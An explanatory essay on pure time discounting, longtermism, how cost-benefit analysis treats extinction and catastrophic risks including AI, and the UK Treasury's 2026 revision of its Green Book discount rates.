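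Mogensen suggested in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that moral philosophers agree on a pure discount rate (δ) of zero partly because they have neglected reasons of partiality. Parfit had raised two objections to discounting on those grounds in 1984. First, partiality may let parents spend more on their own children than on strangers' children, but it does not let them poison strangers' children, and climate change and leaking nuclear waste look more like poisoning than like a failure to give. Second, people owe something even to complete strangers, so the weight on distant descendants should stop falling at some point, whereas a constant positive δ pushes it towards zero.

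### What Koopmans and Diamond proved

Another defence of discounting is mathematical. Arrow thought that Tjalling Koopmans had given a "crushing answer" to those who wanted δ to be zero. Koopmans asked what a consistent ranking of endless futures would look like, with each future written as a list of welfare levels, one for every generation. Adding up the levels does not work. A future in which every generation has a welfare of 2 is plainly better than one in which every generation has 1, but both totals are infinite.

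Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that some simple conditions on the ranking imply impatience for broad classes of futures. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, sets out the five conditions that Koopmans used in a later version:

- **Continuity:** a tiny change in each generation's welfare cannot make a future jump in the ranking.
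- **Sensitivity:** in at least one case, changing only the first generation's welfare makes a future better or worse.
- **Independence:** the right trade-off between some generations does not depend on how well off the others are.
- **Stationarity:** if two futures begin with the same welfare level, deleting it from both and moving everything else forward one period leaves their order unchanged.
- **Monotonicity:** if no generation is worse off in one future than in another, that future is at least as good.

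Only one kind of ranking meets all five. It adds up the generations' welfare with weights that shrink by a constant factor,

u(x₁) + αu(x₂) + α²u(x₃) + …, with α between 0 and 1

where xₜ is what generation t has and u converts it into welfare. Since α is 1/(1 + δ), δ has to be positive. Roughly speaking, independence allows the adding up, and stationarity makes each generation's weight the same multiple of the one before.

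Continuity then rules out equal weights. Suppose α is 1, and the first generation can give up one unit of welfare so that every later generation gains a tiny amount ε. Infinitely many gains of ε add up to more than one unit, so the sacrifice is worthwhile however small ε is. But when ε reaches zero, the sacrifice is a pure loss, so the ranking jumps. In a similar but more concrete example from Arrow, only the first generation can make an investment that pays out for ever, and impartiality requires it to give up nearly everything.

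A ranking of futures is impartial if swapping the welfare levels of two generations never makes a future better or worse. In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965), Peter Diamond proved that no complete ranking can be impartial and continuous while also counting a future as better whenever some generation gains and none loses. He credited the result to Menahem Yaari.

An example shows the conflict. Suppose welfare ranges from 0 to 1. In future A, the first generation has welfare 1, and later generations have 0.5, 0.25, 0.75, then the remaining eighths, then the remaining sixteenths, and so on forever. Future B is the same except that the first generation has 0.

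| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 | All later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Eighths, sixteenths, … |
| A, rearranged | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | The same |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | The same |

A is better than B, since generation 1 gains and nobody loses. The rearranged A is as good as A, because it only swaps welfare levels between generations. In the rearranged A, every generation is within 0.25 of its welfare level in B. Rearranging eight generations in the same way reduces the largest gap to 0.125, sixteen reduces it to 0.0625, and rearranging more can make it as small as one likes. By continuity, B must then be as good as A, which contradicts the claim that A is better.

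### Does the proof justify discounting?

The economist Lars Svensson showed in 1980 that a complete, impartial ranking of futures is possible without continuity. Luc Lauwers and William Zame later proved that nobody can write such a ranking down, so no official could apply it. Its existence follows only from certain axioms of set theory. Lauwers prefers to give up completeness and accept that some pairs of futures have no order.

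Chichilnisky and colleagues avoid the problem by accounting for the risk of extinction. If the expected number of people who will ever live is finite, and there are upper and lower limits on how well a life can go, then an undiscounted total is coherent. With a steady population of 8 billion and a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, the expected future contains about 8 trillion years of human life, a large but finite number. The method fails if population grows faster than extinction risk reduces the expected number of people.

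Partha Dasgupta has perhaps the most useful reply for policy, which is that even if the proofs require a positive δ, one as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰% a year would satisfy them. They therefore give no reason to prefer Nordhaus's 1.5% to Stern's 0.1%.

Koopmans and Diamond also did not clearly intend the results as advice to governments. Koopmans wrote that he had set up his conditions to study an individual consumer, and Diamond later told Stern that the results should not settle how to treat future generations. Koopmans declared an ethical preference for neutrality between generations, but in his 1975 Nobel lecture he described denying distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption as "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin."

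Lauwers uses a forest to show how much harm discounting future welfare could do. People can cut trees at a rate that the forest survives, which gives every period a welfare of 0.25 for ever. Or they can hold back for n periods at a welfare of 0.1, cut everything over the next n periods at a welfare of 1, and leave nothing for anyone afterwards. For any small positive discount rate δ, the best version of the destructive plan scores 0.3025, compared with 0.25 for the sustainable plan. If each period is a year and δ is 1%, that version has 80 years of restraint, 80 years of felling and then no forest. With a δ of 0.1%, each phase lasts about 800 years, but the forest is still destroyed.

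Graciela Chichilnisky has proposed adding to the discounted sum a second term that depends only on welfare in the very long run. In the forest example, giving that term a little over 17% of the total weight is enough to save the trees.

### Should a government follow its citizens?

Most people are impatient, and a democratic government should arguably respect that. *Valuing the future* (Hepburn, Pearce and colleagues, 2003) starts from the principle that individuals' preferences should count unless there are very good reasons to the contrary. The economist John Leahy observed that textbook models routinely use the private discount rate as the social discount rate.

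In *Discounting for climate change*, a draft of the same survey, Greaves contrasts two views of whom a government should serve. Stephen Marglin took it as an axiom in 1963 that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present citizens. Arthur Pigou had called the government "the trustee for unborn generations as well as for its present citizens". Anyone who shares Pigou's view can accept that voters are impatient and still reject their impatience as a guide to policy.

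Marglin's view does not by itself yield a positive δ. Greaves points out that impatience about one's own pleasures is no evidence about how to treat other people, and Stern made the same reply to Nordhaus on retirement saving. Many economists consider that impatience a mistake even in private life, and governments do not generally consider themselves obliged to repeat their citizens' mistakes. The Cropper survey did cover distant effects, but a constant yearly rate does not fit the attitudes it found.

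Cowen, Parfit and Broome also argued that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of democracy. Someone who publishes an ethical case for a low rate is trying to persuade voters, as any citizen may. If voters then choose a positive δ, the government has a reason to use it, but they could also choose zero.

### From equal weight to longtermism

If δ is zero, the welfare of future people counts as much as that of people alive now, and if humanity lasts a long time, future people will vastly outnumber them. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and William MacAskill defended a strong form of this view, that far-future effects matter most in the most important decisions people face today. Toby Ord argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that protecting humanity from extinction and other permanent catastrophes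 should be a global priority, largely because of what humanity could still become.

The argument runs as follows:

1. Welfare counts equally whenever it occurs.
2. The future could contain an enormous number of people. If 100 million were born each year for a million years, the total would be 100 trillion.
3. Some present actions predictably affect that future, for instance by changing the risk of extinction or by shaping institutions that last.
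4. A tiny improvement in the far future's prospects can therefore outweigh all of an action's near-term effects. In the example, cutting the risk of losing that future by one in a million saves 100 million lives on average.

That makes such actions the best available. To conclude that people ought to take them, Greaves and MacAskill add that people should choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high and the personal sacrifice is small.

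Even a modest δ defeats the argument for longtermism, because with a steady population and a δ of 1%, the endless future counts for only as much as 100 years of present welfare. But many critics accept that future welfare counts equally and object to a later step in the argument.

David Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), concentrated on how long humanity can expect to last. Suppose that the risk of extinction is r in every century and that each century is worth v. If people survive this century, it and all later ones are together worth v/r on average. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so the gain is

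f × r × v/r = f × v

Removing a tenth of this century's risk is thus worth a tenth of one century's value, whether the risk is high or low. A higher risk does not strengthen the case for reducing it, because it also shortens the expected future that would be saved.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. With a risk of 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 200 centuries. Ord thinks the present is an unusually dangerous period that humanity could get through. Longtermists who rely on extinction risk therefore have to show that the risk will fall a long way and stay low, which is much harder to establish than a δ of zero.

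Another objection is that people may be unable to foresee the effects of their actions centuries ahead. If later events have an even chance of cancelling a reform's benefits in each century, the reform is worth only two centuries of benefits on average, however long humanity survives. This objection is strongest against attempts to shape laws or values, and weaker against efforts to prevent extinction, because extinction cannot be reversed. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Christian Tarsney modelled how quickly such effects fade. He found that the longtermist case can survive, but that it may rest on very small probabilities of extremely large populations. People who refuse to let tiny probabilities dominate a decision would then have a reason to reject it.

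Supporters of person-affecting views reject the way the argument counts people because they hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. People who never exist are not worse off, so on such a view extinction is bad mainly for those alive when it happens. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. These views face what Parfit called the non-identity problem, which arises because large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born. If a country chooses a polluting energy system, most of the people living there a century later would not have existed under a cleaner one. A strict person-affecting view implies that the pollution wrongs none of them as long as their lives are worth living, and few people accept that.

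### Discounting because later people are richer

Someone who gives equal weight to the welfare of people in 2026 and 2126 can still discount money for 2126 if people will be richer by then. Arrow, who rejected a δ of zero, called this growth part of the Ramsey rule fairly uncontroversial.

However, growth gives no reason to discount the value of later people existing, as Ord points out about extinction. It also doesn't justify discounting deaths from Parfit's radiation leak, since being rich does not make dying less bad.

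## How does cost-benefit analysis treat the risk of human extinction?

Extinction risk enters most cost-benefit analyses, if it enters at all, as part of the discount rate, as in Stern's δ of 0.1%. Suppose that in every year there is the same small chance h, the hazard rate, that humanity ends. The chance that it survives t years is then e^(−ht). Multiplying a benefit B by that chance and discounting it at rate r gives

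PV = B × e^(−ht) × e^(−rt) = B × e^(−(r + h)t)

An analyst can therefore add h to the discount rate instead of working out the odds of survival separately.

| Yearly hazard | Chance of surviving 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 1,000 years |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 100 years |

Including a fixed extinction hazard in the discount rate works for a railway, which has no effect on the hazard, but not for a policy meant to reduce it. Analysts compare outcomes with and without the policy and discount both at the same official rate. Because that rate includes the same hazard in both cases, the analysis doesn't count the reduction as a benefit. Suppose a treaty permanently cut the annual hazard from 0.1% to 0.09%. Humanity would then last about 1,111 years on average instead of 1,000, which at a steady population of 8 billion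 means almost 900 billion extra years of human life. An analyst using the official discount factors would record a benefit of zero unless she entered the saved lives separately.

A high hazard rate also makes protective projects look worse. At 1% a year, the allowance for extinction removes 39% of the value of benefits that arrive in 50 years, including those of an asteroid deflection system. That is partly reasonable, since a more dangerous world is less likely to last long enough to use the system. But the deduction is the same even if the system would remove much of the danger.

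### Whose deaths count

Saved lives enter the analysis through the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million for a change that saves one of them on average. The value of a statistical life is then $7 million. US agencies mostly infer it from the extra pay that people get for dangerous jobs, while European ones more often ask people directly. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

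Cost-benefit analysis counts the people who would die in an extinction but not those who would never be born as a result. It therefore treats a catastrophe that kills everyone as only about 1% worse than one that kills 99% of people and leaves 80 million survivors. Analysts do count future people when they appraise climate policy, but they assume that the same number of people will live whatever the government does and that only their circumstances will differ.

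The time horizon can exclude more of a policy's benefits. If officials appraise a rule on dangerous laboratory research over the UK's standard ten years, they count only the catastrophes it prevents in that decade.

The method also fails for large risks. Multiplying $7 million by 330 million Americans gives $2.3 quadrillion, roughly 70 times what the country produces in a year. Someone who would pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death cannot pay $7 million to avoid certain death. Multiplication is reasonable only when a policy changes each person's risk by a small amount, as realistic policies against extinction probably do.

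### What present lives alone would justify

Shulman and Thornley argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, even with its omissions, justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes than governments do. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and focused on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters.

Toby Ord estimates the risk over a century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade if the risk is steady. On these figures, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is about 1%, some ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

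Their programme includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. The largest items are $176 billion for ten years of the Biden administration's proposed biodefence spending and $122 billion for the wastewater network. The total is about $320 billion, which they rounded up to $400 billion. They then calculated the benefit to Americans:

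1. The programme cuts the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people. Each American's risk of death therefore falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
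5. The government pays all the costs at the start, and all the benefit arrives ten years later. At a discount rate of 7%, the present value is $1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion.

The programme passes the cost-benefit test, with benefits of $646 billion against costs of $400 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025, and their share of the benefits, $517 billion, also exceeds the cost.

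These assumptions are mostly cautious, and changing them one or more at a time gives quite different returns:

| Assumptions | Present value of benefits | Benefit per $1 of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| Only Americans alive in 2025 count | $517 billion | $1.30 |
| Discount rate of 3% | $945 billion | $2.40 |
| Risk falls by 0.5 points | $3.2 trillion | $8 |
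| Risk falls by 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life, discount rate of 3% | $8 trillion | $20 |
| Risk falls by 0.05 points | $323 billion | $0.80 |
| $100,000 per healthy year of life, instead of $7 million per life | $412 billion | $1.03 |

The discount rate matters much less here than in the climate dispute, because the deaths would occur within ten years. The original programme passes a cost-benefit test at any discount rate below about 12%, so a finance ministry could use Nordhaus's rate, or a higher one, and still approve it.

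The result depends far more on the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley judged that figure rather than deriving it. They asked readers to imagine many worlds like this one, and estimated that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. Their best guess was 0.5 points, and the programme breaks even at about 0.06 points.

If Ord's estimates are right, the programme needs to remove only about a twentieth of the risk to cut it by 0.1 percentage points. Other forecasters' estimates are lower. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, before the release of ChatGPT, the typical forecaster with a strong record put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the typical specialist put it at 6%. A risk of 1% by 2100 is about 0.13% a decade, so the programme would have to remove three quarters of it to achieve the same cut. This comparison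 understates the risk the programme could reduce, because extinction is less likely than a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people. Still, someone who accepts the 1% estimate has good reason to doubt the first step.

For pandemics, Shulman and Thornley made an argument that doesn't depend on such forecasts. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which implies a risk of about 1% a year. Cutting that risk by a fifth, to 0.8%, would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures would cost.

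Safety from a global catastrophe benefits every country, but each government mostly counts the benefits to its own citizens. For a country of 69 million people, roughly the size of the UK, the same risk reduction would be worth about $135 billion, too little to justify funding a $400 billion programme alone. Countries that shared the cost could all gain. Shulman and Thornley noted that a $1 trillion programme would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition.

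### Charles Jones on AI risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual U.S. output per person.

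That is the value of removing the risk completely, and nobody knows how much risk a given sum would remove. Jones therefore modelled spending that becomes less effective as it grows, and varied its effectiveness and the size of the risk. For most of the values he tried, the best level of spending was above 1% of output a year, even when he gave no weight to future generations. In the United States, 1% of output is around $300 billion a year, more than seven times the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's programme.

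In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and people can stop using it at any time. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, which is about 6 in the United States today. Each further year of AI permanently adds 10% to consumption, so it is worth the 1% risk of extinction until v reaches 10% / 1% = 10.

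How soon that happens depends on μ. With μ at 1, consumption has to rise about 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. With μ at 2, consumption has to rise by 57%, which takes about four and a half years and carries a risk of roughly 4%.

In the climate debate, a high μ weakened the case for sacrifice. For extinction risk, it favours caution because it makes additional wealth less valuable compared with staying alive. An official who chooses μ for one purpose therefore also takes a position on the other.

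### Lives that never begin

These calculations require no view about people who will never exist, but taking one can greatly change the answer. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect 8 trillion more years of life, or 100 billion lives of 80 years. If each life is valued at $7 million, a one-in-a-million cut in the risk is worth $700 billion, more than the benefit of Shulman and Thornley's whole programme in their original calculation.

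Shulman and Thornley regard this as the main problem with the longtermist argument as a guide to policy. Many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed, and people with person-affecting views reject it on principle. Anyone who accepts it faces almost unlimited demands. Governments could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, and fund this by cutting pensions and medical care. Shulman and Thornley also warned against a hybrid approach, in which advocates count future lives but judge the cost by thresholds meant for ordinary public spending. Most citizens would find the resulting budget unacceptable.

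Surveys suggest that people have no settled view on whether it is a loss if future people never exist. Stefan Schubert and colleagues found that 23% of people judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wiped humanity out. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. The answers may reflect the weight people give to an attractive future more than a fixed view about non-existence.

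### A political aim for longtermists

Shulman and Thornley concluded that longtermists should ask governments only for measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. They argued that this policy would be democratically acceptable, because people would mostly be paying for their own safety, and that it would reduce the risk of extinction or permanent collapse by almost as much as a policy designed for that purpose.

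They reasoned that the two policies share most of their best measures, and that each further measure reduces risk by less. In an invented example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and wastewater monitoring would halve the chance that it spreads out of control. Either alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would cut it by only 0.25 more. They argued that because governments have done so little, the measures that pass a cost-benefit test would achieve most of the possible reduction in risk. They estimated that the world spends under $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic AI risk.

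Refuges are the clearest exception. A shelter that lets a few thousand people survive and rebuild could prevent extinction while saving hardly any of the people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges through what they call altruistic willingness to pay, meaning what citizens would give to uphold their moral commitments. An average of $5 from each American would come to $1.65 billion a year. US agencies have already used such values. The Department of Justice, for example, counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. Longtermists could try to raise the figure by persuading people.

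They also want longtermists to keep to this policy in private, and not to press for more once governments have adopted it. People may refuse to work with longtermists at all if they suspect that longtermists would impose heavy burdens whenever they had the power.

The weakest part of this case is the claim that the policy would reduce extinction risk "by almost as much". The pathogen example illustrates diminishing returns but does not measure them. If the effective way to reduce AI risk were to slow the technology down, at great cost to people now alive, an ordinary cost-benefit test might reject it. And for someone who believes that extinction would prevent 100 billion lives, even a small remaining difference in risk matters. Shulman and Thornley's best reply is that the stronger policy is not really politically available, because a government that tried to close that gap would lose the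 support of most of its citizens.

They suggested writing the test into US executive orders, statutes and regulations. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act requires officials to assess such risks, but it does not require agencies to include them in cost-benefit analyses. When the White House budget office rewrote Circular A-4, its guidance on these analyses, in 2023, some commenters on the draft asked for instructions on catastrophic and existential risk. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to restore the 2003 version, which has no such instructions.

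### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that cost-benefit analysis can break down completely when catastrophe is possible. This argument is known as the dismal theorem.

The weight on an extra pound, c^(−μ), rises quickly as consumption c falls. What matters is whether the probability of a disaster falls faster than the weight rises. Suppose that μ is 2 and that each halving of future consumption is half as likely as the one before:

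| Future consumption, as a share of today's | Probability | Weight on an extra pound | Probability × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1% | 4 | 0.04 |
| 1/4 | 0.5% | 16 | 0.08 |
| 1/8 | 0.25% | 64 | 0.16 |
| 1/16 | 0.125% | 256 | 0.32 |

The entries in the last column double at each step, so their sum grows without limit. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should give up almost everything they have to guarantee one extra pound to people in the future. If each halving were a tenth as likely as the one before, the entries would shrink and the total would be less than 0.07. The result therefore depends on the probability of disasters that nobody has observed.

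Weitzman argued that limited evidence leads people towards the infinite case. Scientists have to estimate both the centre and the spread of the possible outcomes. When they have little data, allowing for doubt about the spread makes extreme outcomes much more likely than a bell curve would suggest. In his model, the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks even more slowly than in the table.

Nordhaus replied that the result holds only under special conditions. The infinity comes from a formula in which an extra pound becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. Applied generally, the same reasoning implies that societies should spend nearly everything on preventing asteroid strikes and every other imaginable disaster. People do not behave as if the worst outcomes were infinitely bad. They accept a small risk of death for a modest rise in pay, and economists use this trade-off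 to estimate the value of a statistical life.

Weitzman avoided the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he tied to something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. The result is then finite but depends heavily on the minimum chosen. He took this as a reason to distrust precise climate estimates, not as a reason to spend without limit.

The theorem also does not cover extinction directly, because it concerns the value of an extra pound to poor survivors, and extinction would leave no survivors to benefit from it.

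### The UK's catastrophe term

The UK's old 3.5% discount rate included 1 percentage point for catastrophic risk (L). Freeman and Groom reported in their 2026 review that L combined extinction risk, individuals' risk of dying and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified proportions. If it had all been extinction risk, humanity's chance of surviving a century would have been 37%. Even Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century is equivalent to only about 0.18% a year. Because the proportions were unspecified, an analyst could not remove the allowance for obsolescence when assessing a project that was unlikely to become obsolete.

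The reviewers recommended keeping L at 1% but for a different reason. Freeman and Groom (2016), in *Discounting for Environmental Accounts*, had already defended the figure as a small premium for risk, needed because ordinary projects bring most of their benefits in good times. Under the older Arrow–Lind theorem, a government can ignore such risk because it spreads each project's gains and losses over so many taxpayers. Freeman and Groom found this hard to support, since spreading a risk does little good if the losses come when everyone is poorer.

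Their estimates of the premium were up to 0.5% from models of social welfare, closer to 1% from surveys, and 1.9% from market evidence, so the choice of 1% is a compromise. They propose accounting for obsolescence in the forecast of each project's benefits instead of in the discount rate, and removing individuals' risk of dying from the rate altogether.

Under the old guidance, the possibility of disaster raised the discount rate. Freeman and Groom instead subtracted 0.5 percentage points from the risk-free rate to account for rare economic disasters, because people who fear a collapse have more reason to save. This is the same mechanism as Weitzman's, but its effect is modest rather than infinite.

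For some projects they went further. What they call social insurance projects protect society against severe shocks and bring most of their benefits when the economy is shrinking. Their examples include pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. For these, L would be −0.5% instead of 1%, so the rate would be 1.5% at first and lower after 30 years. Departments would need the Treasury's explicit agreement to use it. The effect on a benefit of £1 million grows with time:

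| Year of benefit | Present value at the proposed standard rates | Present value at the proposed social insurance rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | £744,000 | £862,000 |
| 30 | £412,000 | £640,000 |
| 100 | £78,000 | £339,000 |

The lower rate adds only about 16% to the benefits of a ten-year programme like Shulman and Thornley's, but it matters much more for protection that lasts for generations. The argument for the lower rate assumes that some people survive the disaster and are poor enough to value help highly, so it applies better to a severe pandemic than to extinction. The cost-benefit case for preventing extinction would still have to rest on the deaths avoided.

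Officials would also have to decide which projects qualify. The IFoA, the UK's professional body for actuaries, welcomed the idea in its response, *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), and gave flood defences, climate adaptation and resilient infrastructure as examples. Many of these projects might fail the reviewers' test, because a flood defence protects one area and the worst floods need not coincide with a national recession.

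HM Treasury changed the Green Book's approach to discounting on 28 October 2026. The University of York reported that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The new headline rate of 3% equals the reviewers' 2% risk-free rate plus their 1% for L, so the Treasury has in effect kept the old 1 percentage point. The headline rate does not show whether the Treasury also accepted the new reason for L or the 1.5% rate for social insurance projects, since it could have rejected either and still arrived at 3%.

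## Which discount rates do governments prescribe?

Officials rarely choose the discount rate themselves. UK departments and their public bodies must follow HM Treasury's Green Book for proposals that involve significant public spending, and the Treasury expects them to use it for regulations too. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have adopted it, many English local authorities require it, and charities may have to use it when they bid for central government money. An AI adviser working for any of these bodies would have an official rate to apply if it had the current edition.

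### The UK's 3.5%

From 2003 until October 2026 the UK rate was the Ramsey rule plus the allowance for catastrophic risk, L:

r = δ + μg + L = 0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1% = 3.5%

The 2% for growth was the average annual rise in consumption per person between 1949 and 1999. The 3.5% rate applied to the first 30 years, falling to 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. These are forward rates, so each applies only to the years in its own band. To discount a benefit in year 100, an analyst divides by 1.035 thirty times, by 1.03 forty-five times and by 1.025 twenty-five times.

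The original schedule continued past year 300, where the rate reached 1%. Since 2018 analysts have stopped at year 125. For very long-term projects they also had to repeat the calculation with δ at zero, to show ministers how much the result depended on giving less weight to later welfare.

### How the 2026 review reached 3%

Freeman and Groom kept the structure of this formula, changed most of the numbers and added a term for rare economic disasters. They also gave the range they considered plausible for each number.

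| | Old value | Plausible range | Recommended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.5% | 0 or 0.5% | 0.5% |
| μ | 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 1.25 |
| g | 2% | 1% to 1.75% | 1.5% |
| Rare disasters | None | −1% to 0 | −0.5% |
| Risk-free rate | 2.5% | | 1.875%, rounded to 2% |
| L | 1% | | 1% |
| Headline rate | 3.5% | | 3% |

The lower growth figure matches the long-term assumptions of the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official forecaster, and the growth of consumption over the past 50 years. The higher μ is closer to the 1.3 that the Green Book already used to compare rich and poor people alive today. Freeman and Groom wanted 1.25 for both purposes, since it is odd to weigh inequality differently within and between generations.

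These two changes almost cancel out. The growth part of the rate, μg, fell from 2% to 1.875%, and rounding the total up to 2% restores the difference. The half-point cut in the headline rate therefore equals the new adjustment for disasters. Without that adjustment, the same formula would give about 3.4%. The new rate does give greater weight to the future, as the University of York said, but δ is unchanged, so the reason for the cut is a view about economic risk rather than a decision that later people matter more.

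Taking the lowest plausible value in every row gives a risk-free rate of zero, and taking the highest gives about 3.1%. With 1% added for risk and a flat rate, £1 million in 100 years would be worth £370,000 today at the bottom of the range and about £18,000 at the top. Freeman and Groom narrowed the choice by checking their estimate against bond yields, their survey and other countries' guidance, which mostly pointed to about 2%.

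### Effects over a century

Freeman and Groom also revised the declining part of the schedule, replacing the US interest rate history behind the old one with UK consumption data from 1830 to 2025. They found that ordinary ups and downs in growth are too small and short-lived to justify much of a decline. Doubt about whether the economy will settle into a long period of slower growth does justify one, by reasoning that resembles Weitzman's argument about an uncertain rate. Many people in their survey expected growth to drift from 1.5% to 1% over the next century.

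They recommended 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125. The table shows what £1 million would be worth today under their schedule and under the two that the old guidance required for very long-term projects. The old schedule with δ at zero used 3%, 2.57% and 2.14% for the same three periods.

| Year of benefit | Old standard rates | Old test with δ at zero | Proposed standard rates |
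|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | £356,000 | £412,000 | £412,000 |
| 60 | £147,000 | £192,000 | £196,000 |
| 100 | £51,000 | £77,000 | £78,000 |
| 125 | £27,000 | £46,000 | £45,000 |

The proposed standard rates give future benefits almost the same weight as the old test with no pure time preference. Someone who opposed pure time preference under the old guidance would get nearly the result they wanted, though for a different reason. They could still argue for cutting the new rate by another half a point, because it includes the same pure time preference (δ) as the old one.

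### One answer or several

Freeman and Groom wanted to abolish all tests of how the result changes with the discount rate, including the δ = 0 test. They argued that a present value should be the Treasury's single best estimate of the change in social welfare, and that the discount rate should account only for how far away a benefit is and how risky it is. Fairness between generations would be considered separately, with analysts listing a long-term project's undiscounted net benefits year by year so that ministers could see who gains, who pays and when.

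Prescribing a single rate has practical advantages. If analysts may present several, a department can emphasise the one that favours its project, and two departments can reach opposite conclusions about similar projects. Ministers can also understand a list of costs and benefits by date more easily than the effect of changing δ by half a percentage point.

However, the list does not show whether the recommendation depends on δ. Suppose a project costs £60,000 now and yields £1 million in 100 years. Under the old guidance, it failed at the standard rate, which valued the benefit at £51,000, but passed with δ at zero, which valued it at £77,000. A minister who saw both results would know that an ethical judgement decided the matter. Under the proposal, the minister would see a present value of £78,000 for the benefit and a list showing a cost in 2026 and a benefit in 2126. The project now passes,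 but those figures would not show how close the decision was or which assumption it rested on. Freeman and Groom themselves describe long-term appraisals as hypersensitive to the rate, which is a reason to show the sensitivity as well as to distrust the total.

For effects beyond 125 years, and for projects as large or long-lasting as nuclear decommissioning, they want to replace the schedule of discount rates with what they call explicit welfare analysis. In outline, analysts would estimate how well off people would be with and without the project, and compare the welfare directly. This would give weight to effects after year 125, which currently get none. It would also allow for projects that change the economy's growth rate, whereas the Ramsey rule assumes that projects don't. But comparing the welfare of people in 2100 with that of people in 2200 still requires a δ, so analysts would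 still have to make a judgement about time preference, in the welfare comparison instead of the discount rate.

### Health and nature

Freeman and Groom also recommended abolishing the separate 1.5% rate for health. Analysts would instead convert health into money, let its value rise as people get richer and discount it at the standard rate. If the value of a year of healthy life grows by 2% a year, discounting it at 3.5% is almost the same as discounting it at 1.5% with no growth. At the new 3% rate, however, the effective rate would be only about 1%, so a year of life saved 30 years from now would count for 75% of one saved today, up from 64%.

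They favoured the same method for nature, with the value of ecosystem benefits rising by default at the rate of income growth. The headline rate alone therefore does not show how heavily an appraisal discounts ecosystems or lives. An AI adviser that applied 3% to a constant value would undervalue both.

### What the Treasury adopted

The chancellor, John Healey, adopted the main recommendation in September 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Wider societal impact ‘is the reason we became academics’* (2026). He confirmed the 3% rate in the Budget on 28 October. Ministers accepted 20 of the review's 23 recommendations at least in part.

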